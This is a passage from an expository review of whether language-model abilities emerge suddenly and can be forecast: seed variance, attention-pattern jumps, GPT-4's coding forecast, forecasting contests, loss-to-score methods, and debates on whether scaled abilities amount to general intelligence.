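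The researchers checked two of the four thresholds with continuous metrics. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability the models assigned to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score began improving earlier, but a model can achieve that merely by becoming less overconfident. They did not check the mathematics problems this way, although all-or-nothing scoring is most likely to mislead there because the problems take several steps. The value of 2.2 has no meaning outside this experiment, since loss depends on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens.

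### Identical models that learn different things

Researchers usually train each model only once, which is a weakness of all these curves. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Harvard researchers trained small transformers to add, using 200 different seeds at each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so the models had to add longer numbers than they had seen.

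At many model sizes, the training runs either added long numbers well or mostly failed, and few scored in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high once successful runs outnumbered failed ones.

As a simplified example, suppose a training run either fails and scores 0% or succeeds and scores 90%, and larger models succeed more often.

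| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average score rises without a jump, but no single model scores 36% or 54%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 68% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%. The jump may come after size 1, 2 or 3, and the laboratory would probably conclude that the ability becomes possible at that scale. In most other cases, the score falls at least once as size increases.

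The runs still separated into two groups when the Harvard researchers replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, so the scoring rule did not cause the split. There was also a real minimum size, with successful runs appearing suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most runs still failed at that point, so a plot of one run per size would have placed the threshold higher.

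Average scores can even fall as models get larger if fewer training runs succeed. This happened on a counting task, where average accuracy dropped over a range of model widths even though the successful runs kept improving. Wei had pointed to language-model tasks on which performance gets worse before it improves, a pattern that scoring rules alone cannot produce. A changing share of successful runs could produce it, but nobody has retrained those large models enough times to find out.

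Retraining even a modest language model hundreds of times costs too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset part of the final layers at random and continued training with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, runs of the version with half a billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or above.

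The split is real and also appears in the loss. But random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, and the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer with a valid letter. A jump in an exam score can therefore reflect a real and sudden change in a model that has learned very little about law or history.

In an experiment on English grammar, researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary. Only the second works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Most models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on such sentences. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because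 they had learned the wrong rule.

### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change behind such random jumps. They used Pythia, a series of open language models with published checkpoints, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. The tasks were simple. In one, the model saw a sequence of numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence without the final 9, which it had to supply. In others, it had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list or pick the right person's name at the end of a sentence.

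All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the copying task, but some smaller models never did. The models that succeeded learned it at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. If every model trains for the same number of steps, small models may stop before the ability appears and large ones after, so a jump during training can look like a jump across model sizes.

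The probability of the right token stayed low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, a gap of at most 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000. At the same time, several attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the few relevant tokens. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do nearly everything else the task required, but its attention heads did not yet focus on the relevant tokens.

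Experiments on artificial tasks show why finding the right places can take so long. In one task, 3 of 16 earlier bits determine each output, and the network has to discover which 3. There are 560 possible combinations, and there would be 12,870 if the output depended on 8 bits. Networks struggled most when about half the bits mattered. Their loss stayed flat and then fell in sharp steps, each of which came from finding the right bits for one output. In another task, networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the text was too long, but learned almost at once when the researchers steered their attention to the right positions.

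A network that searches this way gains little from a nearly correct pattern, which may explain the sudden jumps. More attention heads shortened the search, perhaps because each head tries its own pattern. A different architecture, MLP-Mixer, learned the task with 16 bits about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the other task. The timing of a jump therefore depends on design choices as well as scale.

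In the Pythia experiments, Baherwani and colleagues followed single test examples because different examples of the same task jumped at different times in the same model. A benchmark score averages over hundreds of examples, so it could rise gradually even if the model learned each one abruptly. The same reasoning may reconcile sudden abilities with smooth scaling laws. Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that a language model acquires a vast number of small skills, each in a sudden jump, and that the overall loss falls smoothly because each skill contributes so little to it. The Pythia results support this hypothesis.

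### Seeing a jump coming from the inside

If a jump in ability requires several parts, the first might be detectable before the rest form. Howe (2026), in the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction heads, which let a model continue repeated sequences. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The previous-token head, which the induction head needs, formed a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training run. The 30 runs gained the ability in almost exactly the same order as they formed this head.

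The training loss gave the same ranking but only about 50 steps before the jump, which is closer to detecting the jump than to forecasting it. Howe then applied his forecasting rule, unchanged, to new runs. It gave the right interval for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs in a new artificial language.

The rule failed in two further experiments. In the first, halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, more than doubled the gap between the precursor and the jump. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, forecasting the jump at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor appears. A precursor at step 5,000 gives a forecast of about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. The ratio held in all five runs of a new test. The second experiment used a language in which previous-token heads were useful in their own right.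 Howe set up ten runs so that induction could not develop, and the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten. Combining the precursor with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms.

The forecasts work because researchers already knew how induction heads are built and could watch for the previous-token head, a component that forms earlier. For most abilities that would matter to a developer or a regulator, nobody knows which components to watch for. Howe does not claim that his method works for frontier models, the largest and most capable systems. He points out that their developers usually train one such model at a time and have no comparison runs in which the ability cannot appear. Forecasting a large model's abilities from smaller models is a separate problem and does not necessarily require a known mechanism.

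### What these jumps can tell about AGI

These experiments show that not every jump is an artefact of scoring. Some jumps appear in loss or in the probability of a single token, and researchers have made them happen earlier or prevented them by changing a specific part of the network. But the causal evidence comes from models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and from skills such as copying, completing lists and choosing between two names.

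These experiments don't support the premise that jumps add up to generality. In-context learning is the broadest ability in any of them, and the jump in it is real by every test that researchers have applied. Yet a two-layer transformer makes the same jump, and by the same measure ends up with about as much in-context learning as a model with 13 billion parameters. A two-layer transformer is not close to AGI, so a model can make a sudden gain that is real and broadly useful and still lack almost all other abilities.

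If a model learns thousands of narrow skills at scattered times, its overall ability will grow gradually, even if it learns each skill suddenly. Barak's hurdle argument is a reason to expect sudden jumps on complex tasks, because a task that needs all of twenty skills will stay out of reach until the model has learned the last of them. Which effect dominates depends on how real tasks divide into skills, and experiments with one skill at a time cannot measure that.

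A single large training run with frequent checkpoints could give either side reason to change its view. People who doubt that sudden learning matters at the frontier should reconsider if a demanding ability, such as solving unfamiliar mathematics problems, jumped on a continuous metric across hundreds of varied problems at once. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could make the jump happen earlier by transplanting a few attention patterns. Those who expect such jumps should reconsider if the probability of correct solutions rose gradually throughout the run, or if the problems became solvable one by one at unrelated times. Even a confirmed jump in mathematics would be too narrow to settle the argument about AGI. The relevant finding would be one internal change that improved a model's performance on many unrelated tasks together, including tasks that need abilities present systems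 lack, such as lasting memory.

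## Prediction tests: whether new abilities can be foreseen from smaller models

If a jump in a benchmark score is only an effect of the scoring rule, some underlying quantity has been improving smoothly, and a forecaster who measures it in small models should be able to predict when the score will rise. The Stanford researchers could explain the jumps in arithmetic this way, but as CSET points out, they devised their smooth metrics after others had already seen the jumps. Forecasting a larger model's score before anyone has measured it is harder.

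### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made such a forecast while building GPT-4. A training run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company used small runs to predict the result. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a formula to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute: $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The formula's prediction was very close to GPT-4's actual loss.

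The second was of an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems that ask for a short Python function. A model can try each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law,

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where the average runs over a set of problems P, and α and k are fitted constants. As an invented example, suppose the left-hand side is 4.6 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 1%, and every tenfold increase in compute halves it. The typical pass rate then rises to 10%, 32% and 56% over the next three tenfold steps. A forecaster who lets the small model try often enough to measure the 1% can foresee the 56%. With one attempt per problem, the same forecaster would see almost nothing but failures.

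OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's coding performance before the model had finished training, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

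This is good evidence that some abilities are predictable over a thousandfold increase in compute. But the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. The test left out the hardest problems, where an ability that smaller models lacked entirely might have appeared. OpenAI also did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

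The same report includes a trend that GPT-4 reversed. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking based on the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Extending the downward trend on this task would have produced a poor forecast for GPT-4.

### Forecasting contests

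People can also forecast scores by judgement, allowing for developers' future spending and new techniques. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, with real money at stake. The best score on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, but the score reached 50.3% by the middle of 2022. On the MMLU exam questions, they expected 57% by mid-2022, and the result was 68%. In his later review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt places the results in the far right tail of the predicted distributions, meaning the forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely.

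The contest website contributed to the forecasting errors by limiting how uncertain a forecast could be. In the comments on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, one forecaster gives a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but thinks the MATH result would very likely have been a surprise anyway. Another commenter recalls that the only MATH results available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. This technique can greatly improve mathematical performance without further training, so a forecast based on scale alone would have missed its effect.

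Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for mid-2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th.

Forecasts for 2025 were also fairly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress*. On simple computer tasks the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%, while on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the 2025 forecasts were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth. If AGI is defined in economic terms, revenue is a closer measure of it than any exam score.

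These contests show how often the pace of progress surprises people. They don't isolate the effect of scale, because a forecaster can be wrong about spending or new techniques even if larger models behave exactly as predicted from smaller ones.

### From compute to loss to score

Loss follows compute much more regularly than benchmark scores do, so many forecasting methods work in two stages.

1. The forecaster trains several small models, fits a scaling law to their losses, and calculates the loss that a larger model should reach.
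2. The forecaster plots the small models' scores against their losses, fits a second curve, and reads off the score at the predicted loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form of the second curve as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The table applies both stages to invented results on an exam with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%.

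| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.95 | 30% |
| 10²¹ | 2.70 | 35% |
| 10²² | 2.50 | 43% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 2.34 | 54% |

In the first stage, the part of the loss above a floor of 1.70 shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. In the second, b is 25% and c is −3. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss would change the forecast score by four or five percentage points. But if all three small models had scored 25%, as they would before a jump, the second stage would have had no trend to extend.

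Ruan and colleagues (2024) use public models instead of training their own, in a method called observational scaling. The forecaster collects published benchmark scores from many model families. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying measures of capability can summarise most of the scores. The forecaster uses these measures in place of loss, relating them to both compute and the score on a new task. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that most such methods need either a family of models at several scales or a broad population of models that already scores above chance.

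Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether a relationship of this kind lasts. They gathered the scores of about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. Because post-training differs so much between developers, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given training compute exceed, rather than the average score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these estimates and checked it against models released in the following three months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On hard mathematics problems, the attainable score at the same compute kept rising.

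This is weaker evidence about larger models than it may appear, because Zhang and colleagues compared older and newer models only where their training compute overlapped. That tests whether the curve stays valid over time, not whether it extends to greater scale. Including compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. A baseline that ignored it missed the intended share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues also found that carefully choosing which models to test recovers nearly the same curve at about 20% of the testing cost.

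### Bringing a jump forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) study the case where all the small models score at chance. They use fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on examples of a single task.

1. The forecaster takes checkpoints of a small model, none of which can do the task from a prompt.
2. The forecaster fine-tunes each checkpoint on different numbers of examples. Some checkpoints now beat chance, and the more examples they receive, the weaker a checkpoint can be and still succeed.
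3. For each number of examples D, the forecaster estimates the loss E at which success begins. The score P stays at a floor B until the loss L falls below E, and then rises in a straight line:

$$P = A\max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

4. The forecaster sets D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. E(D) is then the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

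Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models, using only the 3-billion-parameter version to forecast when the 7- and 13-billion versions would improve. They predicted the loss at which improvement would begin to within 0.1 on all four tasks: MMLU, school mathematics problems, everyday knowledge questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. They then discarded the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. For MMLU, it could predict improvement that began at 4.3 times the training compute of the last checkpoint kept. The multiple was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for everyday knowledge.

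These were forecasts of jumps that had already happened. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that success would begin at a loss 0.15 lower, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this forecast against. A difference of 0.15 in loss can therefore mean a model more than four times as large, so the margin of 0.1 in the earlier forecasts is fairly wide.

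Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts, which extend to models trained with four times as much compute, fall far short of OpenAI's, which extended to a thousand times as much. But OpenAI was forecasting performance on problems that its small models could sometimes solve. The two results suggest that long-range forecasts are possible once small models show measurable success, and that forecasts made before then can't look nearly as far ahead.

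### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Jumps in multiple-choice test scores may be hard to predict even if they are artefacts of scoring. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that the score depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one.

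Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. A language model spreads its probability over every token it knows, so the three options together receive only part of it. The usual scoring method ignores the other tokens, calculates each option's share of their combined probability, and gives a point if A has the largest share. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the three shares, so lower is better.

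| Model | A (right) | B | C | A's share | Point | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 50% | 1 | 0.38 |
| Large, wrong options even | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 40% | 1 | 0.54 |
| Large, one tempting wrong option | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 40% | 0 | 0.62 |

The probability of the right answer doubles from the small model to the large one. Even a perfect scaling law for that probability would not show whether the large model earns the point, because that depends on how it divides the remaining probability between B and C. The Brier score gets worse in both cases, so a continuous metric doesn't solve the problem.

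Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the right answer's probability. When they rescaled the probabilities to add up to one across the answer options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers only right or wrong lowered the figure further.

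Larger models often gave more probability to both the right and wrong options, perhaps because they had a better idea of what an answer should look like. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but they leave open whether such trends could be extrapolated accurately.

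Forecasters can fail to predict a jump in exam scores even when the jump comes only from how the exam is scored. Their failure is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the underlying ability arrived suddenly.

### How often the trends hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to see how often scores are predictable. On 18 of them, or 39%, the score improved smoothly as loss fell and closely fitted a simple curve. The researchers sorted the other 28 into five irregular categories. In four of these, scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy to fit, or followed no trend. Only the fifth, which they call breakthrough scaling, resembles emergence.

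Small changes in the experiment could alter the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one set of models but rose and fell in another, where the test had fewer answer options. Scores on yes-or-no questions showed no trend among models whose losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a test of questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of text looked better than others when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

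The 39% figure therefore describes common practice and is not a fixed limit, as Lourie and colleagues accept. Averaging scores also helps with prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in the average over dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks. But a forecaster who predicts only an average could fail to foresee when a system will gain the one ability it still lacks.

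Poor tuning may explain some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the first stage of the forecast, which predicts loss from scale, in models with as few as 4 million parameters. They varied settings such as the learning rate at each model size. With 4 combinations of settings they saw no scaling law, with 16 the results were too noisy to fit one, and with 256 they obtained an accurate law. Such searches are feasible because training a model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 65,000 of the smallest ones.

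The well-tuned scaling laws were fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters and worked for a model of 268 million. For larger models, independent estimates diverged because each implied a different minimum loss. Small errors in the first stage therefore grow as predictions extend to larger models, and the second stage adds more errors. The researchers conclude that small experiments can help developers choose between model designs, but they still regard forecasts of task scores as unreliable.

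Another approach replaces loss with a measurement closer to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers gave models a complete expert solution and measured how well they predicted each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the previous ones. The researchers used measurements from one model's first 80,000 training steps to forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute.

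The new method gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and simpler methods did better on the rest. The trial also followed a single model with 7 billion parameters, so it did not test whether the method extends to larger ones. In a separate experiment, researchers used models with 4 million parameters to predict which of two text collections would produce the better billion-parameter model, and they were right in over 85% of comparisons. Choosing the better of two collections is easier than predicting a score, but it may be all a developer needs.

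### Abilities nobody has thought to test

Every method described so far requires someone to choose a task first. The two-stage method needs scores on that task, fine-tuning needs examples of it, and the proxy measurements need expert solutions to it. None of these methods can identify everything the next model will be able to do. Loss has the same limitation. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, so a developer could expect two future models to have similar abilities without knowing what those abilities will be.

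Some abilities are also hard to test even after someone has thought of them. CSET's example is an experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The models did not seem to help. The experiment took place almost a year after GPT-4's release, and no obvious continuous metric would show how close a model was to being useful. CSET adds that tests can confirm an ability but generally cannot rule one out, because a better prompt might still reveal it.

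Forecasters who predict benchmark scores well can still be surprised by an ability the benchmarks don't cover. Such a surprise is poor evidence that the ability appeared suddenly, since it may have been growing unnoticed.

### What a registered forecast would show

Researchers have tested most of these methods only on models that already existed, so they could adjust the methods until they worked. Forecasts registered before training are much harder to tailor to the result. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

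The most useful forecasts would cover tasks that all current models fail. Outsiders would choose the tasks so that the forecaster could not leave out the hard ones. Each forecast would give a range for both the model's loss and its score. If the loss came out as predicted but the score did not, the error would be in the assumed relationship between loss and score. Tasks with written answers would avoid the problem of wrong options in multiple-choice questions. The forecast would also have to specify the prompting and post-training, since a new technique could raise the score even if scale had the expected effect.

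Repeated success on such tasks would show that even steep jumps in ability can be predicted early enough to be useful. It would also make the argument about timing easier to assess, because forecasts of the compute an ability requires could be compared with developers' plans for future training runs. If abilities repeatedly appeared far earlier than predicted even though loss matched its forecast, that would be the best evidence yet that emergence is unpredictable in practice. Neither outcome would show how general the new abilities are.

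## Tests of generality: whether the new abilities amount to general intelligence

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss fairly well, but the argument that AGI is near also depends on whether the abilities that come with scale amount to general intelligence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often confuse. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on new data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls.

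An experiment could refute the weak hypothesis by showing that the error had stopped falling. Early studies measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, which means that ten times the compute cuts the error by 15% to 55%. But people care about this error mainly because they expect new abilities to follow. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment can refute the strong hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

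According to the compression hypothesis, a model that predicts new text well must have found regularities in its training data, and perhaps a compact simulation of the world that produced them, because memorised text is little help in predicting new text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality behind the text.

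Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint about falsifiability is too sweeping. Researchers can test the strong hypothesis one task at a time, because a forecast for a specific task, such as Snell and colleagues' forecast for the programming benchmark APPS, can turn out to be wrong. Their doubts about measurement are harder to answer. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists treat a test as a sign of some wider ability. Commentators have reported IQs of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin dismiss these figures because the models' results lacked the pattern of correlations found in people. Language models' scores do correlate across benchmarks, but larger models usually train on more text about every subject, which could produce that correlation even if the models have no general ability to reason.

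### In-context learning as a common cause

A long list of abilities may have a single cause. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu and colleagues tried to separate the abilities themselves from the effects of worked examples in the prompt and of instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is post-training on many tasks phrased as instructions, some of which may resemble the test. Lu and colleagues therefore ran about 1,000 experiments comparing instruction-tuned models with base models, which are trained only to predict text. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) describes the results.

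| Model | Prompt | Result on the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Question only | Fails |
| Base | Worked examples, then the question | Solves some tasks |
| Instruction-tuned | Question only | Solves largely the same tasks |

One BIG-Bench task gives clues about the order of five books on a shelf and asks which book is leftmost. Base models fail at such problems unless the prompt includes solved examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning may let a plain request have the same effect as those examples. In their account, in-context learning improves with scale, and a task is counted as an emergent ability once in-context learning is powerful enough to solve it.

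The overlap is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because an easy task would be easy for both kinds of model. Three of Lu's co-authors, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, examined the link more closely in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using 37 tasks. They also trained some models to write their own worked examples before answering, and then gave those examples to the base model. Instruction-tuned models tended to do well on the tasks where base models with examples did well. They infer that a model's original training text limits what it can do even after instruction tuning. But the correlation doesn't establish a limit, since students' marks before and after a course can also correlate when every student has learned something new.

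Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues that gives better causal evidence. Abruptly switching a model's training to text in a new language can destroy almost all its in-context learning within 2,000 steps. The model still learns to predict the new language, but the abilities that would normally follow don't appear.

If Lu and colleagues are right, many of the 137 abilities on Wei's list are uses of one broad ability, in-context learning. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a large base model answers 12, because the answer in each example is one more than the true sum. After a single definition of the invented phrase "winking at pringles" (to indulge in frivolity), models can interpret it in new sentences. Bonial and colleagues doubt that language models reason as people do, but they accept that in-context learning sets these models apart from all earlier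 machine-learning systems. They object that the person who writes the examples has already found the pattern, and the model only has to follow it.

A single broad ability that grows with scale, such as in-context learning, would be better evidence of generality than a hundred unrelated skills. But in-context learning can improve gradually while the tasks it makes possible appear one after another, so it would be weaker evidence of sudden jumps.

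Later models have made part of the case against generality out of date. Bonial and colleagues cite a test in which children and models had to spot a social blunder, such as telling a host who has baked an apple pie that you dislike apple pie. Children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 on average, and the best models scored 0.4. Those models were versions of Flan-T5, which is now several generations old. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no marks for understanding other people's mental states but gave GPT-5 full marks, although they used different tests from the one Bonial and colleagues cite.

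Lu's explanation has not been tested in a comparable way on newer systems. Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied ordinary instruction tuning, not the reinforcement learning used to train recent models to reason at length before answering. Bonial and colleagues extend the explanation to these reasoning models, but they exclude systems that use tools or act as agents. A model that can run a program and check the result may succeed at tasks it fails when it can only write text.

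### Familiar logic in an unfamiliar form

A model that has learned how addition works should also be able to add in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 27 + 15 makes 43. Bonial and colleagues describe a study in which Wu and colleagues (2024) tested large models on base-9 sums and on altered versions of other familiar tasks. The models scored consistently lower than on the usual versions, but still above chance.

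Bonial and colleagues conclude that models can understand what their training data covers but cannot apply it to something new. They take the terms "understand" and "apply" from a classification of learning goals used in education. For example, a student who understands the parts of speech can recognise a verb and explain why it is one, while a linguist who applies that knowledge can work out the parts of speech of an unfamiliar language.

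But a lower score alone does not show that a model cannot apply what it knows. People who add fluently in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, and that would not mean they can't add. Researchers need to know how much people's scores fall when they get the same instructions and a comparable chance to practise.

Bonial and colleagues propose instead that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, with the prompt selecting the relevant ones. They say it would count against this theory if a model could still apply its knowledge in a test where those patterns couldn't help. But training data covers so much that a defender of the theory could attribute almost any success to a distant resemblance between the test and the data. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the resemblance before the test. Niu and colleagues did so for sequences of random tokens. They found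 that models continued the sequences less well when the tokens were rarer in the training data, so even the simple copying that induction heads perform depends partly on familiarity.

### Evidence from inside a model

Two systems can give the same answer by different methods, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside a model. They name five conditions and would speak of emergence when at least some of them hold:

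- A new internal organisation, with a simpler description, arises as the system grows.
- The system changes rapidly from one organisation to another, as in a phase transition.
- The model uses compressed representations of its data to make better predictions.
- The model develops a small set of internal building blocks that it can combine to represent many things.
- Capabilities that the model gained from one task help it with different tasks.

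Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergent intelligence depends especially on the last condition. In their example, a physicist who knows that gravity weakens with the square of distance can adapt this inverse square law to electric charge or sound. A model that learned each case separately might answer the same questions correctly, but it would have several capabilities and no general concept. They say that emergent intelligence remains unproven in language models, which at best show emergent capabilities.

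One piece of evidence is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the model had an internal representation of the board, although the training data contained no picture or description of it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say this representation affects the model's choice of moves. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for that effect weak and mention a later study that found a large collection of rules of thumb instead of a compact model of the game.

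Even clear evidence of compression would not establish generality. The network that learned clock arithmetic has a compact method, but it can do nothing else. To show general intelligence of the kind that Krakauer and colleagues describe, researchers would have to find the same mechanism used in several very different tasks. The paper does mention some evidence of transfer, such as the finding that models trained on language can predict, without further training, how some mathematical systems will change over time.

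Krakauer and colleagues also compare learning by trial and error with learning from instruction. Monkeys and people can both learn by trial and error which symbols belong together in each of two situations, and a characteristic pattern of brain activity develops as they do. If someone explains the task, a person can form the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this kind of learning from instruction in a language model. In-context learning is an obvious candidate, because a single definition changes how a model interprets a phrase. But researchers would still have to show that the model's internal representations reorganise in a comparable way.

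This standard defines intelligence partly by efficiency. Krakauer and colleagues accept that brute force can do the same job as an elegant method. A system that did most paid work by using a very large number of separate skills could therefore meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI without having emergent intelligence. The difference would matter when the work changed, because separate skills are little help with a task that none of them covers.

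### From "Sparks" to a cognitive profile

The claim that language models were already approaching AGI became prominent with GPT-4. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave an early version of the model problems from mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields. They judged that it could reasonably count as an early but incomplete form of AGI. Their approach was informal, relied heavily on examples they had chosen themselves, and provided no scale for measuring how incomplete the model was.

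Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed such a scale, which gives each ability up to 10 percentage points. Their scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show where the newer model improved.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
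| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
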